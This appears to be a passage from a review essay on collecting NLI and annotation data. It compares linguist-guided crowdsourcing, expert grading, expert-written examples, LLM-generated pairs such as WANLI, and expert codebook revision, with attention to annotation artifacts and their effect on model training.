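MNLI-mismatched was not too hard for the models, but it was collected with the old protocol, so it contains the kind of clues that the linguists were trying to remove. Gururangan and colleagues had shown this with their hypothesis-only test. A model trained on Baseline data can gain points on MNLI-mismatched by using the link between "never" and contradiction, while a model trained on the linguists' data has less opportunity to learn that link.

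To use invented numbers, suppose that half of the test examples contain such a clue. A model that relies on clues scores 92% on that half and 72% on the other, while a model that relies on them less scores 86% and 78%. The second model is better at inference without clues, but both average 82% overall. Parrish and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They could have investigated it with the "hard" part of MNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues had released separately, but they report no such comparison.

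Recent evidence suggests that these clues still affect MNLI scores. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from MNLI examples, the accuracy of OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, fell 7.5 points less on examples whose labels a simple classifier could guess from the hypothesis than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", accuracy fell more on those examples than on the rest. Two other open models showed the same pattern, but the four models that the researchers queried through a cloud service did not show it on MNLI. With nouns removed, however, all the models tested did better on new sentences written in MNLI's style than on sentences written to avoid its clues.

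The experiment was also small. Fifteen thousand examples is about 3.5% of the size of MNLI, and each dataset came from only 30 to 37 people. In the fifth round, LitL Chat's out-of-domain scores varied widely between retrainings, which Parrish and colleagues attribute to artifacts from perhaps one or two workers. The model trained first on MNLI had already learned from far more examples, so even much better new data might have made little difference to it.

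The result is evidence against a large benefit at this scale. There is also no sign that the constraints made the data worse for training, whereas the alternative protocols in the 2020 comparison by Bowman and colleagues reduced artifacts but produced worse training data.

### The chatroom and the role of the linguists

LitL and LitL Chat had the same constraints, so comparing them should show the effect of the chatroom. Parrish and colleagues found no measurable effect, and neither group had consistently better results. LitL Chat had more confirmed labels and a weaker overlap clue, but slightly lower agreement. Its final data was easier for the MNLI-trained model than LitL's, although its difficulty had increased more. The groups were small and participation was low, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

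Unlike Baseline workers, LitL workers had banned words, optional challenges, extra pay and emails explaining their mistakes. The experiment measured the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much the linguists' weekly analysis added beyond the effect of having constraints and bonuses at all.

Some of the constraints didn't require a linguist to read new data. Gururangan and colleagues had already linked "some" to entailment, "many" to neutral, and "no", "never" and "nothing" to contradiction, and all five words are on the final banned lists. Word overlap was also a published weakness, so the researchers could have written the overlap options before the first round. A fourth group with a fixed set of constraints from earlier papers and the same bonuses would have shown how much the weekly revisions added.

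The background-knowledge option is more clearly a product of the linguists' work, since it came from reading the first round's hypotheses. No test isolated its effect, and scores on the knowledge category of the GLUE diagnostics did not significantly improve.

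## Other ways to spend expert time on data

The linguists who worked with Parrish and colleagues changed the instructions and left the writing to crowdworkers. In other projects, experts have graded the writers, written the examples themselves, or labelled data and set the labelling rules. Several of these projects produced better test data, with items that people answer well but models don't. Evidence of better training data is rarer, and one of the clearest gains came from a project in which a language model wrote the examples and crowdworkers reviewed them.

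### Grading and selecting the writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomized trial on multiple-choice questions about short passages. They preferred this task to NLI because readers can usually pick the best of four answers even when a question is slightly ambiguous. They assigned Mechanical Turk workers at random to four protocols:

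- Baseline: workers wrote two questions per passage, with no further guidance.
- Justification: workers also explained the reasoning that each question required.
- Expert grading: workers took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three small practice rounds. After each round, three experts graded at least four questions per worker. They judged whether the question had a clear answer, how closely someone would need to read the passage, how creative the question was and whether the wrong answers were tempting. Workers received their scores, and the top 80% moved on.
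- Crowd grading: this worked in the same way, but after the first practice round the best workers took over the grading.

Each protocol produced about 1,500 final questions. To find out whether the questions were hard or just ambiguous, the researchers had ten people answer about 500 from each protocol. The linguist experiment lacked this kind of check. The table shows accuracy on the questions where the answers were unanimous.

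| Protocol | People | RoBERTa | Gap (points) | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | $1.75 |
| Justification | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | $2.00 |
| Crowd grading | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | $5.00, plus expert time |
| Expert grading | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | $4.23, with expert time |

Expert grading doubled the gap between people and RoBERTa. For UnifiedQA, a stronger model, the gap was 6.7 points with expert grading and 2.9 points for the baseline. These figures come from only 271 and 340 questions, so the standard error of the seven-point difference for RoBERTa is between two and three points. It is somewhat larger if questions by the same writer resemble each other.

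Expert grading also made more questions ambiguous. Answers were unanimous for 58% of the sampled questions, compared with 71% in the baseline. When the sample includes the contested questions, UnifiedQA's gap is no larger than in the baseline (3.0 points versus 3.3). Anyone using this method to build a test set would therefore need to pay for extra answers and discard the questions on which people disagree.

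Crowd grading worked less well, probably because the grades were less reliable. Agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.65 for the experts and 0.33 for the workers. The questions in the crowd protocol also became harder mainly between the first and second practice rounds, the only point when experts had done the grading. Only a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, so the trial can't show whether questions became harder because people learned to write better ones or because the weaker writers were no longer taking part.

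The harder questions gave no clear benefit as training data. Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the other three. On any one test set, the choice of training data changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, and expert grading had no consistent advantage. Each dataset had 1,500 questions, a tenth as many as each group wrote in the linguist experiment, so only a large benefit would have been visible.

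The extra cost of expert grading comes from preparing the writers, which takes a tutorial, practice rounds and about half an hour of expert time per worker. Once the writers are ready, each further question costs $1.75, the same as in the baseline. If the final group had written ten times as many questions, the extra cost would have fallen from $2.48 to about 25 cents per question.

The trial also offers some indirect support for the linguists' approach of constraining the task. Its hardest questions were easier for models than the questions in QuAIL and CosmosQA, two datasets whose creators had directed workers toward particular kinds of question, such as those about causes or the order of events. But those datasets also used different kinds of text from the trial, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

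### Writing the examples

Experts can also write the data themselves, without crowdworkers. For *IndoNLI*, Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) collected NLI examples in Indonesian from 27 computer science students and five of the paper's authors, who each had at least seven years of experience in language technology. The five experts had to tag each pair with the kind of reasoning it required, such as arithmetic, idioms or negation, and spread their examples across these kinds. They wrote about 3,000 pairs, all of which became test data.

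The best model trained on the students' pairs, XLM-R, scored 82.3% on new pairs by students and 70.3% on the experts' pairs. People improved from 85.1% to 89.1%, so ambiguity can't explain the model's drop. But part of the drop arises because the model had learned from the students' writing and then met a different style. Mahendra and colleagues also trained XLM-R on a machine translation of MNLI, which neither group had written, and its accuracy fell much less:

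| Training data | Students' test pairs | Experts' test pairs | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students' pairs | 82.3% | 70.3% | −12.0 |
| Translated MNLI, cut to a similar size | 76.7% | 71.1% | −5.6 |
| All of translated MNLI | 80.4% | 75.7% | −4.7 |
| People, for comparison | 85.1% | 89.1% | +4.0 |

Even with all of translated MNLI, the gap between people and the model widened from 4.7 points to 13.4. The experts' pairs are therefore a better test, though the 12-point drop exaggerates how much harder they are.

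Word overlap may partly explain the mismatch. XLM-R got 90.1% of the experts' neutral pairs right but only 56.6% of their entailments. In the students' writing, neutral hypotheses shared the fewest words with their premises. The experts' entailments had similarly low overlap, so a model that had learned to associate low overlap with neutrality would make these errors.

A hypothesis-only model did worse on the experts' pairs (46.0%) than on the students' (59.8%). This suggests that the experts' pairs have fewer artifacts, but the evidence is limited because the model was trained only on students' sentences and couldn't have learned patterns specific to the experts. Word counts are more direct evidence of fewer artifacts. The PMI between *tidak* ("not") and contradiction was 1.24 in the students' data and 0.84 in the experts'. Nobody trained a model on the experts' pairs, so the study can't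 show whether they would make better training data.

Physicians left clear artifacts when they wrote MedNLI, a dataset of about 14,000 pairs based on clinical notes on intensive-care patients. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a fastText classifier on the hypotheses alone and got 62.6% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Their score falls between those Gururangan and colleagues got with the same classifier on SNLI and MNLI.

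The physicians relied on medical versions of the crowdworkers' formulas. For entailments, they replaced specific terms with general ones, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For neutral sentences, they supplied a plausible cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient in an altered mental state. For contradictions, they negated the premise or described the patient as healthy. Of the pairs that described the patient as healthy, 84% were contradictions.

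The physicians had much the same prompt as SNLI's crowdworkers. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that experts short of time have good reason to write correct but trivial inferences. IndoNLI's experts knew what makes an NLI example too easy, and their instructions required variety. Such knowledge and instructions probably help more than knowledge of the subject matter, but the two datasets differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

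### Judging what a language model has written

A language model can do the writing instead, leaving people to judge the results. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built a dataset of 107,885 NLI examples in this way:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MNLI and picked out the quarter of examples on which its confidence in the right label varied most during training. Earlier work had found that such examples make models more robust.
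2. For each one, they found four similar examples with the same label and gave all five to GPT-3, which wrote new pairs on the same pattern. From a pair in which a 5% chance of being free of defects implies a 95% chance of a defect, GPT-3 produced one in which 1% of seats are vacant and 99% are occupied.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs that RoBERTa was least settled about.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining pair. They could also revise it or throw it out.

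The filter in the third step had to work on pairs that had no label yet and had played no part in training. Liu and colleagues therefore ran each pair through copies of RoBERTa saved at different stages of its training on MNLI, and computed

$$\sigma_i = \max_{y}\ \mathrm{SD}_e\big(p_e(y \mid x_i)\big)$$

Here p_e(y | x_i) is the probability that the copy saved at stage e gives to label y for pair x_i, and SD is the standard deviation across stages. A pair's score is the largest of the SDs for its three labels. If three copies put the probability of entailment at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the SD for that label is about 0.24. A pair scores zero if every copy gives it the same probabilities.

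RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on the new WANLI data than when trained on MNLI, which is four times as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, from 32.4% to 41.1% on ANLI, and from 68.5% to 72.7% on the GLUE diagnostic set. Training on WANLI alone also worked better than training on WANLI and MNLI together on seven of the eight test sets.

This is an exception to the earlier null results, but it comes from a different kind of test. Bowman and colleagues and Vania and colleagues looked at whether NLI training helps with other language tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues tested on NLI itself. Liu and colleagues' test is closer to the out-of-domain test in the linguist experiment. It was also a much fairer test for a benefit, because they had about seven times as much training data as each linguist group and their test sets came from many sources instead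 of all being written the way MNLI was.

WANLI's hypotheses contained weaker clues to the label than MNLI's. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MNLI. But a classifier that saw only the premises scored 42.9% on WANLI, so its premises also contained clues to the label. MNLI can't have this problem because each of its premises comes with all three labels.

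It is unclear how much of the gain came from the human reviewers. They revised only 3.5% of the examples they kept, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to build versions of the dataset with one step left out. The careful choice of patterns and the filtering may have mattered more. In pilot rounds, reviewers who revised freely often reintroduced the familiar artifacts, so the researchers asked for minimal changes. Because the reviewers were crowdworkers, the project shows what a different division of labour can achieve, but not what experts would have added.

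Without those earlier steps, a language model leaves more clues than people do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the models' data, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. Their fuller study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), found that a simple classifier using only ten words got over 60% right on each model's data but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

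Some of these habits closely resemble the crowdworkers'. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, well above its score on SNLI, so GPT-4 seems to use similar formulas more consistently. Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than for SNLI. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. The contrast with WANLI suggests that the prompt also matters, since GPT-3 had a different set of examples to imitate each time, while the later models worked from one fixed prompt and often copied words from it.

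### Labelling, and writing the rules

When the text already exists, experts can still improve the data by labelling it more accurately. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps a model that learns from the labels. Crowdworkers, students, the language model Gemma 3 and an expert separately labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to record which aspects of the restaurant, such as food or service, the reviewer judged in each sentence and whether the judgment was favourable. The harder task was to also mark the exact words for each aspect.

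The table shows F1 scores for one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, after training on each set of labels. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

| Source of training labels | Easier task | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 85.64 | 65.46 |
| Students | 85.71 | 69.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 84.85 | 66.24 |
| Expert | 86.39 | 71.47 |

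Using the expert's labels instead of the crowdworkers' raised scores by less than a point on the easier task and by six points on the harder one. Two older methods gained more on the harder task, about 9 and 13 points. One exception was Gemma 3, which did best with 50 examples it had labelled itself, perhaps because they matched its own way of doing the task.

Unlike the grading trial and IndoNLI, this is direct evidence that expert work can improve training data, but it is only one small study. The "expert" dataset came from a single doctoral student, who revised labels they had originally helped to curate. When Donhauser and colleagues pooled the models' results, the significant difference they found on the harder task was between crowdworkers and students.

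The method of combining labels may also have favoured the expert. Crowdworkers often disagreed about where a phrase began and ended, and a label was kept only if a majority had chosen it, so their dataset ended up with noticeably fewer labels. The single expert's labels didn't need majority agreement. Some of the six-point gap may therefore reflect missing labels rather than poorer judgment by the crowdworkers.

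The doctoral student accepted 93% of the existing labels unchanged. Those labels may well have been right, but people who review a suggested answer also tend to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this tendency with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions. Five people labelled every excerpt in each condition, and a majority vote determined the final labels.

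In the main set of conversations, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from changes in the human labels. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful they were.

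Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since the task was subjective and a suggestion can point to something a reader missed. But a test set made this way can't fairly score the model that supplied the suggestions. WANLI's reviewers avoided this problem because they saw each new pair without a proposed label. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be harder to sway.

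Experts can reach far more data if they improve the rules that others follow. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two education specialists who had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling what tutors do in mathematics lessons. It had 29 labels, plus "none". The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 utterances. They then looked for the utterances on which the models disagreed most, using a normalized entropy:

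$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here p_c is the share of the n models that chose label c for utterance u. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If three of six models choose one label, two choose another and one chooses a third, the score is 1.46/2.58, or about 0.56.

The specialists gave input on these difficult cases in three ways, and GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and rewrote the rules. The six models then applied each version to 4,032 utterances that the specialists had labelled during the original project.

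| Rules | Specialist's time | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest codebook | | 53.4% |
| Model's revision, with no expert input | none | 53.1% |
| Specialists edited the model's revision | 0.9 hours each | 53.7% |
| Specialists answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours each | 60.5% |
| Specialists labelled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours each | 64.9% |
| Codebook after six months | about 300 hours each, for the whole project | 57.8% |

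For the two middle methods, these are the best versions that He and colleagues tried. Editing the model's draft barely helped, while labelling difficult cases and explaining each choice helped most. Specialists using that last method saw no model predictions, so they could not rely on a suggested answer.

He and colleagues conclude that their method can shorten months of work to days, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The specialists had already finished the six-month project when they labelled the 120 difficult cases, so their three hours drew on what they had learned. A newcomer's explanations might have been much less useful. The specialists had also labelled the test utterances, and they tried the three methods in the same order, with the most successful last.

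Another weakness of the comparison with the six-month codebook is that the specialists wrote that codebook themselves, while a language model wrote the revised rules for other language models to follow. Rewriting alone can't account for the gain, since the model's revision without expert input was no better than the original. But no one had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the finished codebook, and doing so might have closed some of the seven-point gap.
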